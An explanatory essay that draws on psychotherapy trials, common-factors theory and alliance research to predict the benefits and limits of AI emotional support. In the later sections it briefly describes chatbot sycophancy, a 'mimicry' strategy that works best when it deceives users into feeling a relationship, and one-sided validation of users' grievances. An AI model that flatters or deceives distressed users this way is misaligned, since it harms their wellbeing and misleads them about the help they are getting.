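# What psychotherapy outcome research predicts about the benefits and harms of AI emotional support

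## How talking treatments are tested, and what AI emotional support is

In psychotherapy, a trained person uses conversation and psychological methods to help someone change how they feel, think or behave. Psychotherapy outcome research measures whether such treatment works, for whom, and how often it does harm. Its standard method is the randomised controlled trial, and researchers have published more than a thousand over the past fifty years. AI emotional support is comfort, advice or therapy-like conversation from an AI system, whether or not its makers built it for that purpose. It has been widely used for only a few years, and most people who seek it use products that weren't designed as treatment. Psychotherapy researchers have studied for much longer what happens when distressed people talk regularly to someone who is trying to help.

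### A trial from recruitment to follow-up

In a trial of therapy for depression, researchers advertise for volunteers or ask clinics to refer patients, then screen them and admit those whose symptoms pass a set threshold. Everyone fills in the same questionnaires. A random sequence then assigns each person to therapy or a control group. The staff who enrol people must not know the next assignment, or they could steer the people most likely to recover into therapy. With enough participants, random assignment makes the two groups similar in severity, income, family life and everything else that affects recovery, so a later difference between them is probably due to the treatment.

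Therapy then begins, and it averaged about nine sessions in the 460 depression trials collected in *Effectiveness of Psychotherapy* (Harrer, Miguel and colleagues, 2025). When it ends, everyone fills in the questionnaires again, and some trials repeat the measurement six months or more after the start to see whether the gains last. Careful researchers count everyone they randomised, including those who quit. People often quit because the treatment is not helping, so leaving them out makes it look better than it is. Only 166 of the 460 trials met all four quality criteria that Harrer and colleagues checked: a properly random sequence, concealed assignment, assessors who did not know who had received what, and an analysis of everyone randomised. No design removes the weakness that patients know whether they are getting therapy and are usually the ones filling in the forms.

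Two of those forms recur throughout the AI trials. The PHQ-9 asks how often, over the past two weeks, a person has had each of nine problems:

- little interest or pleasure in doing things
- low mood or hopelessness
- too little or too much sleep
- tiredness
- poor appetite or overeating
- feeling like a failure
- trouble concentrating
- slowness or restlessness that others could notice
- thoughts of self-harm or of being better off dead

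Each answer scores from 0 ("not at all") to 3 ("nearly every day"), for a total between 0 and 27, and clinicians commonly treat a total of 10 or more as a sign of likely depression. The GAD-7 measures anxiety the same way, with seven questions about nervousness, uncontrollable worry, worrying about too many things, trouble relaxing, restlessness, irritability and fear that something awful might happen. Its total runs from 0 to 21. Neither form has questions about loneliness or reliance on the source of help.

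Because trials use different questionnaires, researchers convert the results to a common scale, the effect size. They subtract one group's average from the other's and divide by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely individual scores spread around the average. Suppose 100 people enter a trial with an average PHQ-9 score of 16. Ten weeks later the control group averages 13 and the therapy group 9, with a standard deviation of 5.5 points. Dividing the 4-point difference by 5.5 gives an effect size of 0.73. (Hedges's g, the version that Harrer and colleagues use, includes a correction for small samples, which here would shrink the figure by less than 1%.) If the scores follow a bell curve, about 77% of the therapy group finish with a lower score than the average control participant. The groups still overlap considerably, and a randomly chosen person from the therapy group would have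 a lower score than a randomly chosen person from the control group about 70% of the time.

The control group in this example also improved by 3 points without any therapy. This is common because people tend to join trials when they feel at their worst, and many would have recovered somewhat anyway. Without a control group, researchers would have credited the therapy with all of the therapy group's 7-point improvement.

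### What the control group gets

An effect size depends on the control group as well as the treatment. Participants on a waiting list get the therapy after the trial ends. Those in usual care get whatever the local health service would have offered anyway, which can range from antidepressants and regular appointments to almost nothing. An active comparator is another form of help, such as a different therapy or the same number of hours of supportive conversation. Researchers need an active comparator to test whether a therapy works better than talking to an attentive listener, because a waiting-list trial can only show that it works better than waiting.

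Comparing a treatment with a waiting list tends to make the treatment look better, for several plausible reasons. People who know that therapy is coming may put off other things that would have helped, such as seeing a doctor or confiding in a friend. Some are disappointed at having to wait. They also miss out on the attention and hope that the therapy group gets in addition to the treatment. In the worked example, if the control group had received decent usual care and finished at 11.5 points instead of 13, the therapy group would still finish at 9, but the effect size would drop from 0.73 to 0.45.

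### How well psychotherapy works

The broadest recent synthesis, by Harrer and colleagues, covers 1,029 trials with 85,952 adult patients and applies one method to twelve mental health problems. The table shows its effect sizes alongside the share of trials that used a waiting list.

| Problem | Trials | Effect size (g) | Trials with a waiting list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phobias | 37 | 1.25 | 81% |
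| Post-traumatic stress disorder | 102 | 1.18 | 66% |
| Obsessive–compulsive disorder | 32 | 1.18 | 47% |
| Social anxiety | 61 | 0.95 | 84% |
| Generalised anxiety | 45 | 0.86 | 71% |
| Panic disorder | 64 | 0.83 | 64% |
| Problem gambling | 26 | 0.80 | 69% |
| Depression | 460 | 0.73 | 34% |
| Prolonged grief | 29 | 0.49 | 48% |
| Borderline personality disorder | 27 | 0.46 | 0% |
| Suicidal ideation | 78 | 0.34 | 21% |
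| Psychosis | 68 | 0.32 | 0% |

Psychotherapy works, and its average benefit for depression and anxiety is large. But differences in control groups probably explain some of the gap between the top and bottom of the table. More than four in five trials for phobias and social anxiety used a waiting list, while no trial for psychosis or borderline personality disorder did. Control groups can't explain the whole gap, because obsessive–compulsive disorder ranks near the top even though under half of its trials used waiting lists.

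The table leaves out two kinds of studies that matter for AI. Harrer and colleagues excluded studies of unguided self-help, where a person works through a book or program with no human helper, because it is often considerably less effective than help with human support. Most AI emotional support is unguided. They also excluded head-to-head comparisons between established therapies, so the table can't show whether one talking treatment works better than another.

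In supportive therapy, the therapist offers empathy, positive regard and a chance to talk things through, but leaves out the techniques that define other treatments. Researchers often use it as a comparator for that reason. Harrer and colleagues note that it can relieve depression by itself, though its average effects are often lower.

That finding adds to an old dispute about which ingredients of therapy matter. Specific factors are those that belong to a particular treatment, such as the exercises in cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT) that teach clients to test their gloomy beliefs against evidence. Common factors are those that most therapies share, such as the relationship with the therapist and the expectation of getting better. Herbener and Damholdt (2025), in *A Theoretical Framework of the Processes of Change in Psychotherapy*, start from these definitions in their account of therapy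 by chatbots and robots, and judge the evidence too inconclusive to say which set of factors contributes more.

### Therapy chatbots, general assistants and AI companions

*Generative Confidants* (Volpato, Stumpf and DeBruine, 2026) describes emotional support as care, empathy, reassurance and alternative perspectives that ease intense feelings and help people through personal difficulties. Three kinds of AI product now provide it.

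A therapy chatbot is a program built to relieve psychological symptoms. Early ones such as Woebot followed scripts, but newer ones, such as Slingshot AI's Ash, run on large language models, the technology behind ChatGPT. *Support-Seeking After Market Withdrawal of a Purpose-Built AI Well-Being Tool (Ash)* (Stamatis, Kruzan and colleagues, 2026), written mostly by Slingshot staff, argues that the developers of a purpose-built tool, unlike those of an all-purpose one, train the underlying model further for mental health conversations, add safeguards and test them before release, and reward the model during training for health outcomes and clinical appropriateness as well as, or instead of, user satisfaction. The evidence it cites for Ash's effect on loneliness comes from trials with no control group, so it can't show how much of the improvement would have happened without the app.

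General assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini handle many kinds of tasks, and people often start using them for emotional support without planning to. In *Engagement-Optimized Care*, Vecchione, Ye and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 Americans who already used chatbots for their emotional wellbeing, some of whom also kept a diary for four weeks. Most had started with work, study or planning and had moved on to personal matters without quite noticing. The researchers had also invited users of therapy chatbots, but all 18 participants used general assistants.

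An AI companion is a chatbot designed to act as a friend or partner. Electronic Specifier's *Four in five young people in the UK* lists its typical features as a human-like avatar, a personality the user can customise, and long-term memory. Replika, one of the best known, reported more than 40 million users in 2025, according to *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026), though that total may include people who no longer use it.

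Users move easily between these categories. After Slingshot withdrew Ash from Britain in January 2026, Stamatis and colleagues asked former users where they now got support. Of those who replied, 27% relied mainly on general AI assistants, 8% on a private therapist and 5% on the National Health Service, while 26% had no source of support. These shares are rough because only 5.3% of the people invited replied, and they had been heavier users than the rest.

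Estimates of how many people use AI for emotional support vary by survey and by the population surveyed. In February 2026, 10% of US adults said they ever used chatbots for emotional support or advice, and 4% for companionship, according to Pew Research Center's *Search and work are the most common uses for chatbots* (2026). Pew Research Center's *1 in 5 adults under 30 say they get emotional support* (2026) gives 20% for adults under 30 and 2% for those aged 65 and over. Among Americans aged 12 to 21, *AI Chatbot Use and Disclosure for Mental Health* puts the share who have asked a chatbot for mental health advice at 19%, or about 8.2 million people.

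Surveys that ask broader questions or sample narrower populations produce higher figures. The AI Security Institute's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* describes a survey of 2,028 people in Britain that asked about companionship and social interaction as well as emotional support. A third had used AI for these purposes in the past year, 8% did so weekly and 4% daily. The Imagining the Digital Future Center (2026), at Elon University, counts 27% of American internet users as "AI companion users", but this figure measures a way of using AI, including ChatGPT and Gemini, rather than the use of companion apps. Surveys limited to people who already use AI also find figures of around a third. Enock and Margetts, in *Large Language Models in the UK*, found that 31% of regular users used chatbots for personal and emotional support. In another study, reported in Gawel's *One-third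 of users employ AI for mental health support* (2026), nearly a third of adult users had used AI for mental health support, as had almost half of those in severe psychological distress.

For all adults, Pew's 10% is the most cautious of these figures, and even that means tens of millions of Americans.

### How far the comparison with therapy goes

Therapy research is a good place to start because therapy and AI emotional support both consist of conversation about personal trouble, and to a large extent the same people use both. In *Exploring Real-World Use of AI Chatbots for Mental Health Support*, a survey of people who use chatbots this way, 42% were in psychological treatment and another 40% had been in the past. Ueda, Birnbaum and colleagues (2026), in *Help-Seeking in the Age of AI*, surveyed 1,805 American adults under 50 and found that those with moderate to severe symptoms of depression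 or anxiety had 1.7 times the odds of using AI for mental health support each week. The conversations can also look alike. Herbener and Damholdt cite research in which trained psychotherapists could not reliably tell transcripts of human therapists from those of chatbots.

Therapy in a trial has a structure that AI emotional support lacks. The patient has been assessed, and the therapist works to a plan, usually under supervision, for a fixed number of sessions. When someone turns to ChatGPT, nobody has made a diagnosis, nobody will review the case, and the conversations have no planned end. In Ueda and colleagues' sample, 5.5% were heavy users, which meant, for example, at least an hour a day on three or four days a week. A month of such use takes more hours than a course of nine weekly therapy sessions. Vecchione and colleagues argue that rapport is no substitute for clinical judgement,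 accountability and the capacity to challenge habits that keep distress going. Of the young Americans who had asked a chatbot for advice, 63% had told no one about it.

Many users also have milder problems than trial patients. They are lonely, stressed or stuck in a quarrel, but have no disorder. A person who scores 4 on the PHQ-9, a depression questionnaire, can't improve by 5 points, so even excellent support would show little effect on it.

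Most AI emotional support is therefore closer to supportive listening, or to befriending, in which a volunteer regularly visits or phones someone for company and talk. This makes supportive therapy a better guide to its effects than the full range of treatments in the table, but it probably overestimates the benefit, because in trials a trained person delivers the therapy. A sensible first guess is that AI support has an effect on depression above zero and well below 0.73.

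Beyond that first guess, the forecast depends on why talking helps, and there are four main views. The most hopeful for AI is that empathy, expectation and the alliance (the agreement and bond between client and therapist) produce most of the benefit in any therapy, and that software can supply much of this. Others think the relationship helps because there is another person in it, so even a perfect imitation would lose part of the benefit. Defenders of technique expect a chatbot to help when it gets people to practise methods such as facing what they fear, and think the relationship need only be good enough to keep them practising. The fourth group starts from the harms that therapists already know about and predicts that unsupervised support will make some users worse, including some who find it comforting.

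## The view that shared ingredients do most of the work, and software can supply many

In 1936 the American psychologist Saul Rosenzweig noticed that therapists with quite different theories got similar results, and suggested that these results came from whatever their methods had in common. He compared the therapists to the runners in *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland*, whose race ends when a Dodo announces that everybody has won. Psychologists still use the term "Dodo bird verdict" for the claim that all therapies work about equally well.

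Rosenzweig said little about what the shared ingredients were. Jerome Frank described them more fully in *Persuasion and Healing* (1961), and Simply Psychology's *Are All Psychological Therapies Equally Effective?* lists his four components. The patient has an emotionally charged, confiding relationship with a helper. They meet in a setting that feels safe and identifies the helper as a healer. The helper explains the patient's distress. Frank also called this explanation a myth, which implies that it has to make sense to the patient but need not be scientifically correct. The patient and helper then carry out a ritual based on the explanation. Psychoanalysts and cognitive behavioural therapists both provide an explanation and a ritual, though very different ones.

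### Do all therapies work equally well?

The modern evidence for the Dodo bird verdict comes from trials that randomly assign patients to one therapy or another. Flückiger, Willutzki and colleagues (2024), in *Psychotherapy Works*, conclude from such trials that "bona fide" therapies are about equally effective. A therapy counts as bona fide if the therapist has at least a master's degree and the treatment meets two of four further conditions, such as having a manual or being a recognised form of therapy. The definition is meant to exclude comparison treatments that researchers have weakened. In one trial they cite, therapists in the "nondirective" group were not allowed to give suggestions, advice or coping methods.

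Pooled results for depression fit the verdict well. *The Role of Common Factors in Psychotherapy Outcomes* (Cuijpers, Reijnders and Huibers, 2019) lists a meta-analysis of 41 comparisons in which CBT and other therapies differed by only 0.01 standard deviations. In another, of 16 comparisons, CBT outperformed supportive therapy by 0.10, a gap small enough to be due to chance. Differences don't seem to emerge later either. When researchers followed up patients after psychodynamic therapy (a descendant of psychoanalysis) and after other bona fide treatments, neither group improved relative to the other.

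Other comparisons do show gaps. For post-traumatic stress disorder, eye movement desensitisation and reprocessing (EMDR), in which patients recall a trauma while moving their eyes from side to side, beat CBT by 0.43. For psychosis, befriending did worse than other treatments by 0.37. Defenders of the verdict attribute such gaps to unfair comparisons and researchers' allegiance to their own methods. Allegiance is a real problem, since a review of 29 meta-analyses found a correlation of .26 between it and researchers' results. But as Cuijpers and colleagues point out, unfair comparisons can't explain the EMDR result, because both treatments are bona fide.

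The befriending result matters more for AI, since much AI emotional support resembles befriending, though psychosis is a far harder test than loneliness or stress. A chatbot doesn't meet the definition of a bona fide therapy, which requires a therapist with a master's degree. Even if the Dodo bird verdict were entirely right, it would show only that trained therapists get similar results with different methods.

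### Wampold's three routes to change

The best-developed theory of common factors is the American psychologist Bruce Wampold's contextual model. In this model, therapy begins with a bond between patient and therapist. Patients decide quickly whether they trust a therapist, and more of them quit after the first session than at any other point, according to *Artificial intelligence-based psychotherapy* (2025), an essay that applies the model to chatbots. If the bond forms, therapy can help in three ways.

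One is a real relationship, in which the two people are genuine with each other and see each other realistically. Wampold thinks that contact with a caring, empathic person is good in itself, especially for patients whose other relationships are few or poor.

Another shared ingredient is expectation. The therapist explains what has gone wrong and what would put it right. Someone who has panic attacks might learn that a racing heart is a false alarm, and that staying in the supermarket until the panic passes will weaken the fear. A patient who believes this has a reason to hope and something to do. The patient has to find the explanation believable, so a therapist may need to adapt it for different people.

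The remaining route is healthy action. Interpersonal therapy gets patients to improve their relationships, CBT gets them to think in more helpful ways, and acceptance and commitment therapy encourages them to be less hard on themselves. Wampold thinks techniques are useful, but he denies that each one works by repairing the particular defect behind a disorder, as an antibiotic kills the bacteria behind an infection. In his account, almost any technique will work if the patient believes in it and it leads to something healthy.

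People who use the theory to defend AI companions can easily forget this last route. A companion that comforts its user every evening but never encourages them to ring a friend, go outside or face a problem leaves out one of the three routes in Wampold's model. The relationship route is also a problem for software. Flückiger and colleagues, including Wampold, now call it the CARE pathway, for caring, attentive, real and empathic, and "real" is the hardest of these for a program to satisfy.

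### How closely the relationship tracks results

Researchers usually measure the relationship between client and therapist through the alliance. In the 1970s, the psychologist Edward Bordin defined it as having three parts: agreement on the goals of therapy, agreement on the tasks for reaching them, and a bond. Clients fill out questionnaires about, for example, whether they and the therapist have the same idea of what most needs work, and whether they respect each other.

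A therapeutic alliance includes agreement on goals and tasks as well as a bond. *The Alliance in Adult Psychotherapy* (Flückiger, Del Re and colleagues, 2018) describes the fifth session of a man in CBT for constant worry. He trusts his therapist and is happy to be told what to do, so the bond seems sound, but he thinks the diary of thoughts he has agreed to keep is silly. The therapist asks what is silly about it, rather than insisting on it or dropping it. The man turns out to be afraid of what an honest look at himself might do to his settled family life, and unsure whether to discuss the diary with his wife. He and the therapist agree on the goal, but they don't agree on the task until they have dealt with these worries.

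Flückiger and colleagues pooled 295 independent studies, published between 1978 and 2017, of more than 30,000 clients. Each study had measured the alliance during therapy and the client's condition at the end. In face-to-face therapy, the average correlation between the two was .278 (95% confidence interval .256 to .299), and only 2% of the studies found a negative correlation. The average was almost the same, at .275, in 23 studies of therapy over the internet. The result is very consistent, considering that the studies used 39 different measures and that the four most common overlap by less than half.

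A correlation of .278 means that the alliance accounts for about 8% of the variance in outcomes, because the share of variance is the square of the correlation (.278 × .278 = .077). For example, if clients' scores on the PHQ-9 depression questionnaire have a standard deviation of 5.5 points at the end of therapy, a client whose alliance rating is one standard deviation better than average should finish about 1.5 points better than average (.278 × 5.5). Predictions made from the alliance therefore have a standard deviation of 1.5 points, compared with 5.5 for the actual scores. Squaring these gives variances of about 2.3 and 30, and 2.3 is about 8% of 30.

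Knowing the alliance rating helps only a little in predicting an individual client's final score. It could reduce the typical error from 5.5 points to 5.3. The rating is more useful across many clients. If both measures follow a bell curve, about 59% of clients with a better-than-average alliance will also have a better-than-average result, compared with 41% of those with a below-average alliance.

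The 8% describes differences in outcome between clients who all had therapy, though people often misread it as the share of therapy's benefit that comes from the alliance. If every therapist formed an equally good alliance with every client, the correlation would be zero, even if the alliance produced all of the benefit. A positive correlation would also appear if clients who were already recovering liked their therapists more, even if the alliance had no effect.

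Other parts of the relationship have their own meta-analyses. *Psychotherapy Relationships That Work III* (Norcross and Lambert, 2018) introduced a set of them for an American Psychological Association task force. The table gives the results for the ingredients that matter most to the contextual model.

| Ingredient | Studies | Clients | Correlation with outcome | Share of variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
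| Real relationship | 17 | 1,502 | .37 | 14% |
| Empathy | 82 | 6,138 | .28 | 8% |
| Agreement on goals | 54 | 7,278 | .24 | 6% |
| Therapist's genuineness | 21 | 1,192 | .23 | 5% |
| Client's expectation of improvement | 81 | 12,722 | .18 | 3% |
| Positive regard | 64 | 3,528 | about .14 | 2% |
| Belief that the treatment is credible | 24 | 1,504 | .12 | 1% |

The figure for positive regard, meaning warmth and acceptance towards the client, is converted from an effect size of 0.28. The percentages can't be added up because the ingredients overlap. A client who finds the therapist empathic will usually also report agreement on goals and a genuine relationship. *Therapist empathy and client outcome*, the source of the empathy figure, discusses the difficulty of separating empathy from the rest of the relationship as a separate problem.

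Supporters of common factors see these numbers as large compared with the differences between therapies. A gap of 0.10 standard deviations between CBT and supportive therapy corresponds to about a quarter of one per cent of the variance in outcomes, about a thirtieth of the share associated with the alliance. Cuijpers and colleagues reject this kind of comparison because the two figures measure different things. The gap between therapies comes from random assignment, whereas nobody assigns clients at random to a good or a bad alliance. These correlations therefore don't show whether the alliance causes any of the improvement.

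### Similar results can have different causes

Even if all genuine therapies turn out to be equally effective, they may work in different ways. Cuijpers and colleagues express this idea with the saying that many roads lead to Rome. Depression affects how people think, what they do and how they get on with others, and a change in one of these tends to affect the rest. A woman who learns in CBT to question the thought that her friends are tired of her may start seeing them again. Another may have fewer gloomy thoughts after her therapist helps her settle a long quarrel with her sister. Both could improve by the same number of points for different reasons.

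The evidence that therapies are equally effective is also weaker than one would expect from the number of trials, because the trials are small. Cuijpers and colleagues put the smallest difference that depressed patients would notice at about 0.24 standard deviations, and a trial would need 548 patients to detect it reliably. In 46 trials that compared CBT with another therapy for depression, the average trial had 52 patients. That is enough to detect only a difference of 0.79 or more, which is larger than the average benefit of psychotherapy for depression over control groups. A trial of this size would probably find "no difference" between a good therapy and one that was noticeably worse.

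Pooling small trials helps, but it doesn't settle whether shared ingredients account for all of therapy's benefit. If they do, the difference between two therapies should be close to zero in every trial, apart from chance. Researchers check this with I², the percentage of the variation between trials that chance can't explain. In the comparison of CBT with supportive therapy, I² was 27%, which is low, but the confidence interval ran from 0 to 59%. The true figure could be zero, as the Dodo bird verdict requires, or substantial.

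Supporters of this view sometimes cite a pie chart from 1992 that credits 30% of patients' improvement to common factors and 15% to techniques, with the rest going to placebo effects and events outside therapy. Its percentages were rough impressions from the literature. A later meta-analysis by Cuijpers and colleagues tried to calculate the shares from trials of supportive counselling. It attributed a third of the improvement to changes that would have happened without therapy, half to common factors and a sixth to techniques. Cuijpers and colleagues warn against relying on their own figures, because most of the trials had serious weaknesses and researchers' allegiances to particular therapies strongly affected the results. They judge that no common factor or technique has yet been proven to cause improvement.

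Their argument is a reason to be less confident in the common factors theory, but it doesn't show that the theory is wrong. Whether the theory is right matters a great deal for AI. If therapies share their active ingredients, a developer can copy those ingredients and expect most of the benefit. But a program that copies only the warmth and the reassuring explanation may leave out what helps if each therapy works through a different mechanism.

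### The case that software can supply the ingredients

Optimists about AI add two claims to the common-factors theory. They argue that shared ingredients help through what the client perceives, and that software can produce the same perception. A therapist's concern reaches the client only through words, tone and timing, so a program that gets these right might have much the same effect.

The step about perception has some support. *Empathy* (2011), an earlier meta-analysis of 59 samples, found that clients' and observers' ratings of a therapist's empathy predicted outcomes better than the therapist's own ratings. A therapist who feels deeply for a client but doesn't show it seems to do less good than her own rating would suggest. Optimists infer from this that a program that feels nothing but comes across as attentive can do good. The studies don't show this, because their clients all believed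 that a person was listening. Critics who think the relationship needs a human partner say the benefit depends on that belief.

Chatbots can already write transcripts that therapists struggle to tell from human ones, which suggests that software may be able to produce this perception. *Artificial intelligence-based psychotherapy* reports that in several studies 60% to 90% of users found a tool useful and encouraging, and that feeling understood was one of the things that mattered to them. However, user satisfaction is a poor substitute for measured improvement, and the people who liked a tool least may have left before they were surveyed.

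Therapists learn to make empathic reflections, which tell the client what he or she seems to feel, and chatbots can produce these almost without limit. Elliott (2023), in *Empathic reflections by themselves are not effective*, pooled 43 samples and found virtually no relation between the use of reflections and how well therapy went. The exchange around a reflection may matter more than its wording. Suppose a man says he shouted at his children again and is told that he must feel guilty. If he is in fact frightened of becoming like his father, the reflection helps only if he says so and the listener changes course. A language model can change course when the user corrects it, but many users won't correct it, because the first guess was plausible and kindly put.

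A trial of internet-based programs for people with mild distress gives another reason for caution. *Conceptual Invariance, Trajectories, and Outcome Associations of Working Alliance* reports that people using an unguided program described an alliance with it, and that the questions about alliance meant the same to them as to people who had a clinician's support. But a stronger alliance went with better results only in the group supported by video. It had no consistent link with results in the unguided group or the group supported by text. A program can apparently score well on an alliance questionnaire without the score predicting better results the way it does in therapy.

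Herbener and Damholdt describe a credibility gap between therapists and chatbots. A therapist's training and recognised place in the health system give clients a reason to believe what they hear before the therapist has done anything. Frank's healing setting served the same purpose. A chatbot has no such standing, so its users may expect less of it and be less willing to do what it suggests. The correlation between credibility and outcome is only .12, but it comes from studies of clients who were already in treatment, most of whom had presumably chosen a treatment they took seriously. We can't tell from it what happens when credibility is much lower.

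Common-factors researchers did not write their lists with software in mind. The next table applies the theory to seven ingredients that people often mention when discussing AI support.

| Ingredient | How it should help | Does this view expect a chatbot to supply it? |
|---|---|---|
| Empathic wording | The user feels understood | Yes, though reflections alone barely predict results |
| Availability | Help comes while the user is distressed | Yes, and better than a therapist can |
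| Freedom from judgement | The user admits what shame would have hidden | Yes, especially if the user is anonymous |
| A rationale | A believable explanation gives hope and a reason to act | Yes, if the user trusts the program |
| Shared goals | The conversations have a direction | Partly; the program has to ask, and many users arrive with no goal |
| Memory | The helper connects today's trouble with earlier ones | Partly; it depends on the product |
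| Accountability | The user does the task because someone will ask, and the helper answers for bad advice | Hardly |

The optimists' strongest argument is availability. *Artificial intelligence-based psychotherapy* points out that waiting lists and long journeys make people more likely to drop out of therapy, and that anonymity attracts people who stay away because of the stigma of mental illness. These benefits don't depend on whether a program can be a genuine partner. Even a small effect is a gain for someone who would otherwise have talked to nobody. The same essay warns that self-guided treatment without monitoring or risk assessment can make people more likely to drop out or get worse.

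A language model asked why someone can't sleep or keeps choosing unkind partners will immediately give a fluent explanation, but one that is hard to check. On Frank's theory, a plausible myth may be enough. The theory assumes, however, that the explanation leads to a healthy task. A user who has described only one side of a quarrel may get a convincing account of why the other person is to blame, which leaves them feeling wronged and gives them nothing useful to do.

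How well software handles goals and memory depends largely on its design. A therapy chatbot can start by asking what the user wants to change, return to that goal each week and record what they tried. A general assistant mostly answers whatever the user types, so agreement on a goal depends on the user having one. The worried man with the diary needed someone to notice that he had stopped believing in the task. A program that offers a different exercise whenever a user complains would have missed that.

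Software is weakest at providing accountability. A program can remind people to do a task, but few will be embarrassed to tell it they didn't. It can't lose a licence for bad advice, and usually no supervisor reads the conversation. Frank and Wampold both describe healing as something society recognises and supports, and *The specificity of psychotherapeutic competence* sums up the contextual model as treating psychotherapy as a social healing practice. On that description, the theory supports chatbots less than optimists suppose.

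Trials can still test this view. If it is right, chatbots based on different schools of therapy should work about equally well. A general assistant that offers a believable explanation and steers the user towards some healthy action should help about as much as a purpose-built CBT chatbot, while a companion that gives only comfort should help less. Users should also improve more if they feel understood and less if they doubt that a program can help.

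Research on supportive therapy also suggests a rough ceiling for the benefit of chatbots. Across 30 comparisons for depression, nondirective supportive therapy did worse than other therapies by 0.20 standard deviations. Subtracting that from psychotherapy's average benefit of 0.73 leaves about 0.5. A chatbot that supplied everything a supportive therapist does might achieve that benefit when compared with a similar mix of control groups. The benefit should be smaller for a chatbot that lacks accountability and can't count on its users believing in it.

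## The view that the relationship helps because another person is in it

In 1966 the MIT computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum published ELIZA, a program that could hold a typed conversation. Its best-known script imitated a therapist in the tradition of the psychologist Carl Rogers, who reflects a client's feelings back instead of interpreting them. ELIZA looked for keywords and turned the user's sentences into questions. If someone typed that they were unhappy, it could ask whether coming here would help, though it had no model of what unhappiness is.

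ELIZA supposedly convinced some users that they were talking to a human therapist, according to *Waiting for a digital therapist* (2023). Its creator, Joseph Weizenbaum, was more troubled by users who knew it was a program. His secretary had watched him work on it for months, yet after a few exchanges with it she asked him to leave the room. He was also shocked that some psychiatrists expected such programs to treat patients. In *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976), he wrote that he had thought helping someone with an emotional problem required sharing in their experience of it. A program has no experience to share, so on this view it lacks what helps people, however well it writes.

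### Gelso's real relationship

What Weizenbaum had in mind is close to what psychotherapy researchers call the "real relationship". The American psychologists Charles Gelso and Jean Carter treat it as one of three parts of the therapy relationship, along with the alliance and the feelings that client and therapist carry over from earlier relationships. Wampold also counts it as a route to change. A client who notices that her therapist looks ill and says she hopes he feels better is taking part in the real relationship, though the remark serves no goal of the therapy.

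The real relationship has a stronger correlation with outcome (.37) than empathy does, but this is weaker support for the view than it seems. Measures of the real relationship overlap heavily with measures of the alliance, as *Evaluating the psychometric properties of the 24-item and 12-item real relationship inventory* (2025) reports. In *Patients' perspective on the therapeutic relationship and session quality*, 700 patients rated their latest session, and the real relationship predicted a better session alongside the alliance. But patients filled in all the questionnaires at once, and someone who enjoyed a session will probably rate everything about it highly. Every therapist in this research was also human, so the correlation compares more genuine therapists with less genuine ones and can't show what happens without a human therapist.

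### Four things a program might lack

One argument is that care is meaningful because the carer gives something up to provide it. Someone who stays on the phone with a friend until two in the morning loses sleep, which shows that the friend matters to her. A chatbot would answer anyone at that hour, so its attention is no evidence that the user matters to anybody. The argument is weaker for therapists, who are paid for their time, but they still have limited hours and can think about only so many people.

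*People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher* (Wenger, Cameron and Inzlicht, 2026) tested part of this view. In three of the paper's studies, with a total of 543 participants, people imagined themselves in a series of situations and chose each time whether a human or an AI would respond. The replies were truthfully labelled. Participants chose the human 57% to 62% of the time, yet rated the AI replies higher. In the first two studies they also thought the AI had put in more effort, which fits poorly with the argument that human support matters because it takes effort to give. People apparently judge effort from the text of the reply. In the second study, however, perceived effort was linked to a larger increase in rated empathy for human replies than for AI ones, so effort may matter more when it comes from a person.

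This view has a better argument when the problem is shame. Suppose a man believes that anyone who knew about his gambling debts would despise him. He tells his therapist, who could despise him but doesn't, and his belief weakens. A chatbot's acceptance gives him little evidence of how people would react. Kabrel (2025), in *When can AI psychotherapy be considered comparable to human psychotherapy?*, makes a related point about personality disorders and trauma from close relationships, where change depends on having a different experience with someone. Kabrel leaves open whether AI can provide that experience.

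A therapist is also accountable for the client and must act if the client talks about suicide. Kabrel thinks this accountability keeps people in treatment when their motivation drops, and cites evidence that even minimal human involvement, such as coaching, can help keep people using a digital program. If so, a product might need only a little of a person's time. *Calibrating trust in generative artificial intelligence for clinical communication* (2026) likewise argues that software can acknowledge distress, but that a responsible professional must remain identifiable when advice requires clinical judgement.

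Another argument for this view is based on physical synchrony. Koole and Tschacher (2016), in *Synchrony in Psychotherapy*, describe how patients and therapists come to match each other in vocal pitch, head movements and skin conductance, a measure of sweating. In their model, matched movement helps to couple activity in the two brains, which gives each person some access to the other's feelings, and over time the patient gets better at managing emotion. The matching is well documented, but the steps from there to recovery are mostly theory. The argument also counts as much against a human therapist who works by text message as it does against an AI.

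The arguments about the listener's effort and the user's shame require only that the user believes a person is listening. The man with the debts would get the same relief from a chatbot if he thought a person had read his confession. The arguments about synchrony and accountability require an actual person, since a user who is fooled still has nobody who will act in an emergency.

*Waiting for a digital therapist* describes three strategies for developers who take the problem seriously. "Mimicry" aims to make users feel that they have a relationship. Woebot, for example, told users "we can get through this together", although it wasn't going through anything with them. Mimicry works best when it deceives people most. With "deflation", developers accept that the relationship is missing and try to make up for it with well-delivered techniques. Some people do get relief from writing about their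 troubles without a helper. "Emulation" would break the relationship into parts, such as trust and empathy, and build each one. If developers can build only the outward behaviour, however, emulation becomes mimicry.

### From digital alliance to digital nexus

Researchers usually measure a "digital alliance" by taking a questionnaire from therapy and replacing "therapist" with "app". In *From Alliance to Nexus*, Cadena, Walther and Brünahl (2026) think this is premature. They argue that agreement on goals means little if the program would have agreed to any goal. They worry about sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy or the user's interests. Therapists, by contrast, sometimes challenge clients, which can cause a rupture, or strain in the alliance, that the two then have to repair.

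They propose the term "digital therapeutic nexus" instead, because a nexus can connect things of different kinds. It has three levels.

| Level | What the system does | What the user does |
|---|---|---|
| Informational | Gives facts or instructions; asks no follow-up questions and doesn't engage with feelings | Asks factual or practical questions and discloses nothing personal |
| Supportive | Validates feelings, asks follow-up questions and gives general advice; avoids confrontation and doesn't monitor ruptures | Confides over several sessions but never pushes back |
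| Transformational | Draws on the user's history, challenges them when clinically appropriate, looks for ruptures and repairs them | Confides in depth, shows discomfort when challenged, works through it and negotiates goals |

Cadena and colleagues give the example of a person who has slept badly since a divorce and fears that everyone else will leave too. At the supportive level, the system offers sympathy and a list of things to try. At the transformational level, it asks about the divorce, earlier relationships and who is around to help, then works out a plan for sleep and work with the user. It must also do this safely without a clinician's supervision. Cadena and colleagues consider the supportive level the riskiest, because users become attached to a system that won't contradict them. They would use alliance questionnaires only for interactions that reach the transformational level.

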